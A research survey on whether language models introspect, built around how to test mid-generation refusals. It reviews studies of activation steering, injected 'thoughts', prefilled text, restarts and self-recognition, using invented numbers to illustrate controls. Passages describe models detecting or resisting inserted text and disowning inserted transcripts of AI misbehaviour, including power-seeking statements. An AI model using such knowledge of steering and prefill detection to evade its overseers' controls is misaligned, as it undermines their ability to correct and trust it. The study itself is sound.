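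A somewhat stronger version uses input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Related words such as "poison" and "arsenic" have similar embeddings, but a word has the same embedding wherever it appears. If the embeddings are averaged over each text, "the captain framed the doctor" and "the doctor framed the captain" have the same average. A classifier that uses these averages can detect topics and telltale words but not who did what.

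Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's opt-outs have a d' of 1.6. If the classifier reaches 1.5, surface cues could explain nearly all of the model's success. The model may still be following the plot, but we couldn't tell from these answers. If the classifier reaches only 0.5, any surface cue behind the refusals would have to be more complicated than vocabulary.

Singh and colleagues used this control to re-examine a well-known positive result. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can report where its hidden states lie along a chosen direction. They ran short first-person descriptions of right and wrong actions through Llama-3.1-8B, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and converted the average's position along the direction into a label of 0 or 1. The model then saw a list of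 sentences with their labels and had to label a new one.

One direction came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral actions. Others came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Accuracy rose as the model saw more examples. It was highest for the moral direction but also substantial for the principal components, especially those that accounted for more of the variation. The components mattered to the argument because most overlapped little with the moral direction and had no obvious meaning. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

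The labels came from hidden states, which are computed from the sentences, so a model might be able to infer the labels from the sentences alone. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on averaged input embeddings to predict the labels for the principal components, using as many labelled sentences as the models had seen. The classifiers matched or beat both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The task therefore doesn't require privileged access, even for directions with no obvious meaning.

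Li and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that they were not claiming any ability beyond ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They valued the method because it let experimenters specify exactly which internal state the model had to report. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model used that state to produce its report.

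Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a second study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Some prompts in that study contradicted what a model knew, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the hidden states favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from labelled examples. Singh and colleagues' classifiers saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that anyone had made a false claim. The classifiers predicted the level correctly 48% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models.

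This comparison is less even than the previous one, because the classifiers trained on about 450 examples and the models saw only 30. It shows that the names contain the information, but not that a model could have learned to use it from 30 examples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also reported causal evidence, which they called preliminary. When they injected a vector for the false answer, the model's predictions shifted accordingly, and they argued that a model relying on superficial patterns would not have reacted. But a model that worked out the level from the two names would also react to a change in its representation of one of them.

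### Labels that no reader could guess

To remove meaning as a cue, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the "moral" and "immoral" labels before training the probe, so the probe learned an arbitrary direction. A model with full access to its hidden states could in principle still report each sentence's position along that direction, but it could no longer infer the position from the sentence's meaning. Accuracy fell from well above chance to about what a model would score by always giving the more common label.

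The drop is evidence that the models originally relied on the meaning of the sentences, but it is weaker evidence that they have no access to their own states. Li and colleagues found that models do worse on directions that account for little of the variation in hidden states, and a direction learned from shuffled labels may well be one of these. A model could have access to a few important states and still fail on an arbitrary one. Singh and colleagues likewise conclude only that the existing evidence doesn't establish introspection.

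In a refusal study, researchers could show the library's model unfinished answers labelled by an arbitrary direction and ask it to opt out whenever a new answer falls on one side. Success would be strong evidence of privileged access, but failure would be only weak evidence against it. To check their word classifier, the researchers could also shuffle the labels "risky" and "safe" and retrain it. Its d' on new novels should then fall to about zero. If it doesn't, information is leaking between the training and test sets, perhaps because two of the invented novels share a plot.

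### Separating the words from the meaning

In ordinary answers, alarming words and real spoilers tend to occur together. Researchers can separate them by writing matched pairs of unfinished answers, similar in length, style and position in the plot. In *The Winter Ferry*, "the murderer confessed in the last act of the passengers' play" sounds like a spoiler but isn't one. "Only the doctor had no need to wonder how the passenger died" contains no accusation but reveals that the doctor is the culprit. The table gives invented stop rates for two models.

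| Unfinished answer | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words, gives the ending away | 80% | 85% |
| Alarming words, gives nothing away | 70% | 15% |
| Plain words, gives the ending away | 20% | 75% |
| Plain words, gives nothing away | 10% | 5% |

The effect of the words is the difference in stop rate between alarming and plain answers with the same meaning, averaged over the two meanings. It is (60 + 60) / 2 = 60 percentage points for Model D and (10 + 10) / 2 = 10 for Model E. The effect of meaning, calculated in the same way, is 10 points for D and 70 for E. D's stops are therefore mostly surface-cue refusals, but E's are not, at least for the words tested. If a word classifier can tell the spoilers in these pairs from the harmless sentences, the pairs still contain a cue that the researchers overlooked.

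E could still be relying on content reading, since anyone who knows the plot would sort the sentences the same way. It could also be reacting to text that seems odd. Singh and colleagues found evidence for this kind of explanation when they re-examined another of Lindsey's experiments. Lindsey told Claude in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. The injected vector doesn't appear in the text, so a correct report requires privileged access. But the model's state was unusual only on the trials with an injection, so "I was injected" and "something is off" were correct on exactly the same trials.

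Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, which left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to push a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi". When the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that none had, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. However, both models also reported injected thoughts on gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 0% of ordinary trials, 11% of injection trials and 49% of gaslight trials.

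The researchers then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third choice. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With another wording of the prompt, Llama reported an injection on 40% of injection trials and 17% of gaslight trials, so it was somewhat sensitive to the difference. But it chose "prompt manipulation" on 38% of injection trials, almost as often as it chose "injection".

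A model could have recognised the gaslight trials just by reading the added lines in the prompt. The models' failure to do so suggests both that they handled the question poorly and that their reports didn't track injections in particular. The experiment therefore does more to weaken the earlier evidence than to show what models lack. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude model. They expect that training could teach models to distinguish the two kinds of interference, but they don't think this would establish second-order representation.

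The equivalent control for the library test is a set of strange but harmless answers. The plot summary might break into rhyme, or the captain might start discussing the price of turnips. If the model stops as often in these answers as it does before a spoiler, it is responding to oddness rather than to the rule.

### Giving another model the same text

A second language model can use the meaning of a text, which a word classifier can't. Researchers can give it the same plot, rule and unfinished answer and ask whether the first model would break the rule if it continued. If the second model predicts this as well as the first model's own opt-outs do, the first model's success doesn't require privileged access. If the second model does worse, the gap may still reflect only a difference between the two models.

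Song and colleagues allowed for such differences in their study of grammar and word prediction. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature. They measured its preference directly, as log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence), and also asked it which sentence was better. They correlated each model's answers with its own measured preferences and with those of every other model. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own measured preferences better than its similarity to the other models would predict.

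They found no such advantage. The analysis used 294 pairs on which at least some models disagreed, because easy items can't reveal self-knowledge. The correlations were weak, never above 0.25, even for a model paired with itself. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result, including on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where models can't agree merely by all being right. These null results come from open models available in early 2025, and a model may have less access to its knowledge of grammar than to what it is about to say. The study is useful for refusal research because of its method, which treats a nearly identical model as the best outside comparison.

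The choice of test cases can also hide the advantage of using a model's own hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. Both kinds of classifier did about equally well across all questions. When the researchers kept only questions on which the models disagreed, classifiers using the model's own states did consistently better on factual questions but not on mathematics. Because the predictions came from the researchers' classifiers, this shows that the states contain private information, not that the model uses it. In the library test, the most informative unfinished answers would be those that one model tends to finish with a spoiler and its near-twin does not.

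An outsider may also need training on how the model behaves. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a different model trained on records of that behaviour, according to a summary in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* proposes a similar test for its own setting, with a separate model trained to predict the first one's responses. Binder's result is among the better evidence for privileged access, but the researchers had trained the models to predict themselves, and Song and colleagues object that the study didn't control for how similar the models were. Singh and colleagues add that a model could succeed by computing the answer it would give and reading off the result, which would be privileged access without second-order representation.

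Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, found a neat way to separate self-knowledge from general skill. In their first experiment, a "writer" model composed sentences to raise or lower a score that the researchers computed from a "subject" model's hidden states. Five models took each role in every combination, including with themselves. If e(W, S) is the writer's success with a given subject, the researchers assumed that for two different models

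e(W, S) ≈ m + a(W) + b(S),

where m is the average, a(W) is the writer's skill and b(S) is how easily the subject's score moves. They then checked whether models did better on themselves than this sum predicts.

None did so reliably. Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, but both moved other models' scores by similar amounts. Most of the scores were hard to guess from the text, but a model could still learn from the feedback which sentences worked. Li and colleagues had also reported that models can control their hidden states, and the effect was much larger when the models wrote their own sentences than when the researchers supplied them. The larger effect may therefore come at least partly from learning which sentences fit a label.

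The second experiment kept the sentence the same, as Aoki and colleagues had done. In their study, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant effect in the expected direction. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, three of ten models moved the score in the instructed direction, by at most 1.8 points. Because the sentence was the same, its words couldn't account for this difference. The result is evidence that a few models have slight control over their internal states, so the original claim wasn't entirely wrong, but it doesn't show that a model detects where its answer is heading.

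The same sum would work for refusals. Several models would predict which of one another's unfinished answers will end in a spoiler, and e would be the d' of those predictions. With invented values of m = 1.0, a = 0.3 and b = −0.1, a model should reach 1.2 on its own answers. If it reaches 1.7, the sum doesn't account for the extra 0.5. Since a model resembles itself more than any other model, the researchers should include near-twins before attributing the extra to privileged access.

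### A rule with no training history

Chat models have been trained on so many examples of harm that researchers can rarely be sure a harmful phrase is new to a model. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing an arbitrary rule. Suppose a model is told to write travel notes, but to stop and print a symbol if it is about to name a river. Developers are unlikely to have trained it to avoid naming rivers, so a phrase it learned in safety training probably can't explain why it stops after "Budapest lies on the".

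Researchers should run the same unfinished notes under different rules. If the rule forbids naming composers instead of rivers, the model should continue past the Danube and stop before Liszt. If the stops move with the rule, a fixed reaction to words in the notes can't explain them. The model may still have turned the rule into a simple cue, such as "stop after *banks of the*", so some notes should mention a parcel from Amazon or a flight to Jordan, where a river's name refers to something else.

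Sentences with open endings give the most information. "From the hotel window you can see the" could continue with "Danube" or "parliament building". The researchers have the model complete each unfinished note many times without the rule and count how many completions name a river. They then restore the rule and check whether the model stops more often on notes that tend to end in rivers. As in the library test, they should analyse stops that come after the name separately.

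The model may also avoid breaking the rule without stopping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that river names appear in 60% of completions without the rule and 5% with it, but the model stops in only 10%. In most of the other completions that would have named a river, it has probably described something else outside the window. That is a sensible way to serve the rule's purpose, but it isn't a refusal, so counting only stops would make it look as though the model had missed the problem.

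Following the river rule would show that a model can stop for a new reason without a trained harm cue, but its ordinary safety refusals may still work differently. The model could follow the rule by understanding its own sentence, yet refuse certain harmful requests because of a stock phrase. An outside reader might also predict the Danube from the unfinished sentence, so the comparison with a near-twin is still necessary.

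### Carrying the stop over to new cases

Transfer tests ask whether a stop that a model learned in one setting appears in another. Suppose researchers train a model to break off with an apology when it is about to reveal the culprit in an English mystery novel. They then change one thing at a time:

- the subject, so that the secret is now a football score or the winner of a baking contest
- the language, from English to Portuguese
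- the format, from prose to a timeline or a dialogue
- the stop response, from an apology to an arbitrary symbol or a note that passes the question to a librarian.

A study of actual safety refusals would change the subject from one type of harm to another. The model gets no feedback or further training, and each trial takes place in a fresh conversation. Unlike a monkey, the model therefore carries nothing over from one trial to the next, so researchers can collect thousands of first encounters.

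They also need to check that the model understands the new material. If it can't tell whether a finished Portuguese answer reveals the score, its failure to stop isn't evidence about its monitoring. The model can also stop less often because its threshold for stopping has risen, even if it distinguishes risky answers from safe ones as well as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that d' is 1.6 in both English and Portuguese, but the criterion rises from 0.2 in English to 1.0 in Portuguese. The model then stops on 42% of risky answers instead of 73%, and on 4% of safe ones instead of 16%.

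A model that passes on all four changes is unlikely to be relying on particular words or formats. But a bilingual person reading the same text would pass too, so the result is consistent with both reading the content and self-specific monitoring. Adding more languages or subjects won't separate these explanations, because a reader who understands the text can handle the new cases as well.

Studies of other self-reports suggest that transfer is often partial. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to report how likely their answers were to be right. They asked each training question many times, measured how consistent the answers were, and converted consistency into a confidence value that matched actual accuracy. Some versions learned to rate single answers,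 some learned to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and some learned both.

The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of single answers separated correct answers from wrong ones on three sets of questions from outside its training subjects. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

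| Test questions | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training models to rate answers also improved their ratings on new subjects, but much less than on the training subjects. For school mathematics, a training subject, the figure rose from 0.53 to 0.77. Training only on rating answers or only on comparing questions did not improve performance on the other task. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models had learned two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one sense of uncertainty. Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, but left Llama worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

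These results make changing the stop response a demanding test. A model that has learned to apologise before a spoiler may not print a symbol in the same place, even if the same internal signal is available for both. Researchers who find no transfer could train the model on two responses and test a third. If the third appears in the right places, the model probably had a usable signal that its first training had tied to a single response.

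In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) tested transfer for a signal deliberately kept out of the text. They trained seven open models to report whether someone had added a concept vector to their hidden states and to name the concept, then tested them on 121 concepts that were not in the training set. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. It gave no false alarms on trials without an injection. Taken alone, this test on new concepts would suggest a fairly general ability to notice interference.

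The ability turned out to be narrower when Rivera and Africa changed how they made the vectors. They compared each new kind of vector with the training kind using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of vectors when the similarity was about 0.7 or higher, and at most 9% when it was below 0.3. They conclude that the model had learned to detect certain directions rather than anomalies in general. Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. In all five models tested on factual questions, the trained version was easier to steer towards a wrong answer than the original, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

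The trained models had privileged access to the injections, since nothing in the text revealed them, but they failed to transfer to unfamiliar vectors. A refusal mechanism could be just as narrow. It might respond when the model is leaning towards naming a murderer but not when it is leaning towards giving a football score, so a failure to transfer doesn't prove that monitoring is absent. To find such a mechanism, researchers would have to test the model on the rule it was trained on, using unfinished answers that a near-twin rates as equally risky but that the model itself would finish differently.

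## Testing whether it matters that the words are the model's own

Researchers can test whether a model is monitoring its own output specifically or just responding to content by keeping the text fixed and changing whose text it is. Transfer tests can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### What a model could know about who wrote its words

Suppose the library's model has written "The stopped watch on the table proves that the". Its hidden states depend on the tokens, not on who wrote them. If a researcher copies the conversation and pastes the unfinished answer into the model's turn, the model computes the same hidden states as before, apart from tiny rounding differences, so it is just as likely to refuse at the next word.

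A *prefill* is text that someone else places at the start of a model's response, as if the model had written it. *On-policy* text is text that the model generated itself. A prefill that exactly repeats on-policy text can't show whether authorship matters, because the model will behave the same way in both cases, whatever mechanism it uses. Authorship can matter in only two ways.

One is a mismatch between what the model was about to say and what appeared. Before each word, the model's states already favour some continuations, and attention lets the model use those states at later tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.7 and "cook" a probability of 0.01. The *surprise* of a word, measured in nats, is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave it. "Doctor" then has a surprise of 0.36 nats and "cook" has 4.6. If "cook" appears, the model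 could detect that the text differs from what it predicted.

How surprising a word is doesn't reliably show who wrote it, though. At a temperature of 1, a word with a probability of 0.01 comes up about once in a hundred draws, and the model then has the same evidence of tampering as if a researcher had inserted it. If a researcher inserts the word that the model was going to write, the model has no evidence of tampering.

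The other possibility is that something affected the original run but is missing from the copy. The researchers may have steered the model while it wrote, or the service may have deleted long reasoning that the model produced before answering. The visible answer is then the same in both runs, but the hidden states differ.

This also determines who counts as an outsider. A second copy of the same model with the same conversation recomputes every state, including whatever the first copy was about to say, so it has the same access. An outsider has to be a different model, or the same model reading the text somewhere else, such as in a visitor's message. Researchers can therefore compare three versions of an unfinished answer:

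- the model's own words, in its own turn
- the same words, in another speaker's message
- another model's words with the same content, in the first model's turn.

If the model relies on reading the content, it should stop about equally often in all three cases. A difference would need further work to explain, because changing the speaker or the author also changes other things.

### The same words under another speaker's label

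Chat models receive conversations with markers that show who is speaking, and training makes these markers strongly influence how the models respond. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how the markers affect error correction. They put a known mistake, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check the work. In other conditions they also repeated the mistake, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory block. A response counted as a correction only if the model explicitly named the wrong claim and rejected it.

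In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one outside label raised the correction rate significantly, and the best label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected an arithmetic mistake in its own reasoning, but it rejected 86.7% of the same mistakes when they also appeared in the memory block.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the outside conditions repeat the claim and the baseline doesn't, and the repetition draws attention to it. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this with one model by adding the framing in steps. Setting the claim apart with brackets or tags alone raised the correction rate, and naming an outside source raised it further. The samples were also small, with only 30 problems per combination.

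Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so the label affected whether they objected openly more than how they reasoned. Refusing is also a way of objecting openly. If the library's model stops less often for a spoiler in its own turn than for one in a visitor's message, it may recognise both equally well but be less ready to object to its own words.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) gives some reason to think that models keep a message's authorship and content partly separate. Editing the internal signal that marks a message as the model's own changed models' answers about who wrote it, but they still answered at least 93% of questions about its content correctly.

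A fairer refusal test would repeat the unfinished answer in the same place in every condition and change only its label. The prompt would attribute the text to either the model or another visitor and end with a request for the next sentence.

### Another model's words in the same turn

Researchers can also keep the label the same and change who wrote the text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open chat models from different developers answer the same 20 questions. Each model then read all the answers, and the researchers measured the entropy of its next-word predictions. Every model's predictions had the lowest entropy, meaning they were most confident, on its own text.

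For Llama-3.1-70B, this held whether the answers appeared in the model's turn, in the user's turn or without any chat format, though the gap was widest in the model's own turn. Before chat training, Llama showed no such advantage. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

Another open model, OLMo-3 32B, has public versions from several stages of training. After training on example responses, it was more confident on its own text only when the text was in its own turn. After DPO, which trains a model on compared pairs of responses, it was more confident on its own text in all three formats. Both methods can use text from other sources, so a model doesn't need training on its own output to show the effect.

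G. and Lindsey describe this as implicit recognition. They trace part of it to surprise. Let H be the entropy of the model's prediction before a word, S the surprise of the word that appeared, and ΔH the change in entropy at the next prediction. They found that, approximately,

ΔH / H = a × (S − H) / H + β

where a and β are constants fitted to the data. A word more surprising than expected makes the next prediction less certain. In chat format β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a word that was exactly as surprising as expected. Outside chat format β was near zero.

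Suppose, with invented values, that a = 0.2, β = −0.3 and H = 0.5 nats. Entropy drops by 30% to 0.35 after a word with a surprise of 0.5, and rises by 10% to 0.55 after a word with a surprise of 1.5. The model would therefore tend to become more certain over a response made of its own words, while words from another source would keep interrupting the decline in entropy. Steering the model's hidden states towards greater surprise also raised entropy, which is evidence that its internal representation of surprise is a cause of the change in entropy.

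This gives the model a running measure of mismatch that a reader of the text lacks. But "recognition" may be too strong a word, because the model may simply predict a familiar style more confidently. The five models were also quite different from one another. Text from a very similar model might produce almost the same confidence as the model's own, which would mean the effect depends more on similarity than on authorship. Greater confidence also doesn't show that the model would treat the text differently, for example by stopping sooner.

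### A restart that the text can trigger by itself

The best test of a factor that the copied text leaves out looks at restarts, which resemble mid-generation refusals. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet. While each model answered, the researchers steered it towards an unrelated subject at every token. Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards body positions, began a lesson on probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. A judge model scored the two attempts 0 and 75 out of 100.

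Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses. In 3.8% of all responses, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. That figure was below 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 responses. The steering never appears in the text, so a model that reacted to it directly would have privileged access.

To test whether off-topic text alone could make the model restart, the researchers prefilled the same model, without steering, with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the prefill, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. Its restarts improved the answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. The model therefore doesn't need to detect the steering to restart.

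The difference in frequency is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers needed long off-topic openings and so excluded questions on which the steered model had restarted early. The steered model's overall restart rate was 7.4%. But the argument doesn't depend on the difference, because it only requires the unsteered model to restart at a substantial rate.

The control also introduces a mismatch. The unsteered model was about to explain probability but had to continue from the middle of a passage about posture. It could have restarted because the passage was off-topic, which any reader could see, or because the passage differed from what it had been about to say. Giving the passage to a different model, or labelling it as written by a visitor, would help separate these explanations.

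McKenzie and colleagues put more weight on what happens after a restart, when the steering continues but the model often stays on topic. They compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text across 447 episodes:

| Steered text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

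The on-topic passages were as long as the model's own text after the restart, so having on-topic text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism that resists the steering, or from the restart being more effective text than an ordinary on-topic passage. Selection may also contribute, because the paper defines these episodes as ones in which the second attempt improved, which leaves failed restarts out of the comparison.

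The researchers also looked for internal features involved in restarting and found 26 that responded differently depending on whether the answer matched the question. Switching these off reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce it. On 20 new questions, the share of responses that restarted and improved fell from 5.0% to between 2.9% and 3.8%, depending on which features they switched off. Each condition had about 240 responses, so this is a difference of only three to five responses.

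The features seem to contribute to restarts, but what they represent is unclear. About half were more active on mismatched answers, and the rest were about equally active on both kinds or more active on matching ones. Even a feature that clearly represented "this answer is off-topic" could be responding to the answer's text as the model reads it.

How often a model restarts is a poor measure of how well it monitors itself, because training and instructions can both raise the rate with little change in how often restarts improve the answer. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented responses in which the speaker goes off-topic, acknowledges it and starts again. The more of these examples they used, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. They used only one training method and never trained the model under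 steering, so a different method might do better. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop when it went off-topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, again with little change in how often restarts improved the answer.

None of these experiments steered a model towards harmful content or dishonesty, and a model might react quite differently to being steered towards a forbidden answer than towards body positions. The researchers also filtered out many abstract features, such as one for rejecting a user's request diplomatically, because it is harder to detect when these push a model off-topic.

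### Changing what the model was about to say

If mismatch matters, a model should react when someone changes its words as it writes. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models answered factual questions. Every model's average surprise over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in a normal answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats.

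The models rarely identified the substitution. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of all answers mentioned that a word had been substituted. When "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to say "That's all!" gpt-oss-20B, which had the largest rise in surprise, mentioned the problem in only 13% of its answers.

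A mismatch can affect a model's predictions without leading to an accurate report. The experiment can't show that the models compared the word with a plan, because any reader would find a stray "rowboat" odd. Testing for that comparison requires changing what the model was about to say without changing the text.

Lindsey did this in the inserted-word experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude had to read a sentence and reply with the word that came to mind, and Lindsey replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked about the word afterwards, Claude called it an accident less often if Lindsey had added a vector for "bread" to its hidden states while it read the sentence.

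The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Adding the vector for the inserted word reduced the disavowals more than adding one for an unrelated word, so a general disturbance, the usual objection to steering-detection experiments, doesn't explain the result. Adding the vector after the reply, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect, so the timing mattered too.

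The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. In Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly past the middle layer, while the model reported injected "thoughts" best when Lindsey injected them about two thirds of the way through the layers. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. The simplest candidate mechanism for the inserted word is a circuit that checks whether the reply fits the model's earlier prediction.

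The visible text was the same with and without the vector, so reading it can't account for the difference. This makes the experiment better evidence of privileged access than the restarts. It's less clear what the model had access to. It may have checked a stored plan to say "bread", or the vector may have made the sentence seem connected with bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable reply when the model reprocessed it. Lindsey checked whether the vector had overwritten the sentence by measuring whether the model could still copy it, but a model could copy a sentence perfectly and still associate it with bread.

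G. and Lindsey tested a related idea with pairs of prompts, one that left the topic open, such as "Think of a food", and one that fixed it, such as "Describe haggis". Chat models tend to settle on a topic before they write anything. Across 50 responses to each open prompt, Llama's chat version covered far fewer topics than the version without chat training. After a prefill such as "Haggis is", the chat version's predictions were less certain when the prompt had left the topic open than when it had specified haggis. The version without chat training showed the reverse.

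The researchers then told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its response. It had to answer the question and then judge whether this had happened. Given open prompts and prefills on five topics, it assigned the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then used patching to replace the keys and values stored for "Think of a food" with those from a run with "Describe haggis", and did the same for the other topics. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

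Patching also worked in the other direction. When the model had chosen its own topic and written the whole answer itself, patching in the values from a prompt about something else made it report a prefill. This happened for all eight topics tested, at one or more of the points where the researchers tried the replacement. The replacement worked even as late as the start of the model's analysis of its own answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it produces a verdict.

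G. and Lindsey interpret the stored values as the model's intention, but the values also contain the question. A model working from the patched values has, in effect, received the prompt "Describe haggis". Any reader who believed that this was the prompt would find an answer beginning "Haggis is" natural and one about pizza out of place. The result shows that the verdict depends on what the model has stored about the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model is using a plan or just reading the question in the ordinary way.

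A cleaner test would keep the question and change only the plan. Researchers would have to alter the model's states directly, as Lindsey did, and check that the model still interprets the question the same way. Running "Think of a food" twice wouldn't change the plan, because the same prompt always produces the same stored values, whichever food the model then names.

The researchers also found that the verdict doesn't rely on the signals behind the change in entropy. They split the patch's effect into the part along the internal directions for surprise and entropy, and the rest. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the full effect. A model could therefore react to foreign text in its predictions without reporting it, or report it for some other reason.

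### Noticing a prefill and resisting it

This separation also appears in behaviour. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between everyday options, such as a wildflower garden or a lawn. They kept the questions on which a model made the same choice across seven phrasings, then inserted text favouring the other option, either as reasoning, as the start of the answer or as an earlier turn.

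The researchers measured *detection* and *resistance*. Detection meant that the model, when asked afterwards, said that some of the text was not its own. Resistance meant that its final choice didn't follow the inserted text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing text that was its own. In 32% to 40% of its trials, it showed either detection or resistance, but not both.

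| Inserted text | Detected but not resisted | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance also depended on different cues. When another model reworded the insertion in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose nearly fivefold, but its resistance hardly changed. When the insertion argued against the model's usual choice instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold, while the odds of detection rose less than twofold. A model that returns to its usual choice may therefore be following a stable preference without detecting that the words were inserted.

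Much of the detection also seems to rely on surface cues. In one test, the model that wrote the insertions was given examples of the target's own answers to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of the answer, and from 9% to 0% for an earlier turn. In some longer transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own.

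These detection rates probably underestimate the model's ability, because it had to answer immediately. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason first, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on inserted and genuine text, so 50% is chance. But in a separate test, models that only had to continue a conversation with replaced turns almost never mentioned the replacement, so a model that can detect foreign text when asked may not use that ability unprompted.

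The researchers chose everyday questions because harmful text would have confounded the two measures. A model that refuses to continue a harmful prefill may have recognised that it didn't write the text, or it may have objected to the content regardless of who wrote it. For example, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted transcripts in which an AI had behaved badly. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so they couldn't tell how often it would have disowned its own bad behaviour.

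A follow-up on ethical questions and statements about seeking power shows how large the confound can be. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% on everyday questions to 86.8% in the follow-up, while the balanced accuracy of its detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Abrupt breaks such as "wait" or "hold on" also rose from 4.9% to 15.8% of the responses that resisted, and to 33.0% when the insertion was reasoning.

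These breaks look very much like mid-generation refusals, but the model almost never attributed the text to someone else. It criticised the question or treated the earlier words as its own mistake. This fits a reaction to the text's content better than detection of a mismatch, though a mismatch could still have influenced the model without appearing in its explanation.

### Applying these tests to refusals

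An ordinary mid-generation refusal follows text that the model wrote itself, so a mechanism that detects inserted text usually has nothing to detect. Researchers who study refusals by prefilling the start of a forbidden answer may be measuring how well a model rejects text it didn't write, which could differ from how well it stops its own. They should therefore start from the model's own (on-policy) text, even though late refusals are rare and collecting them takes longer.

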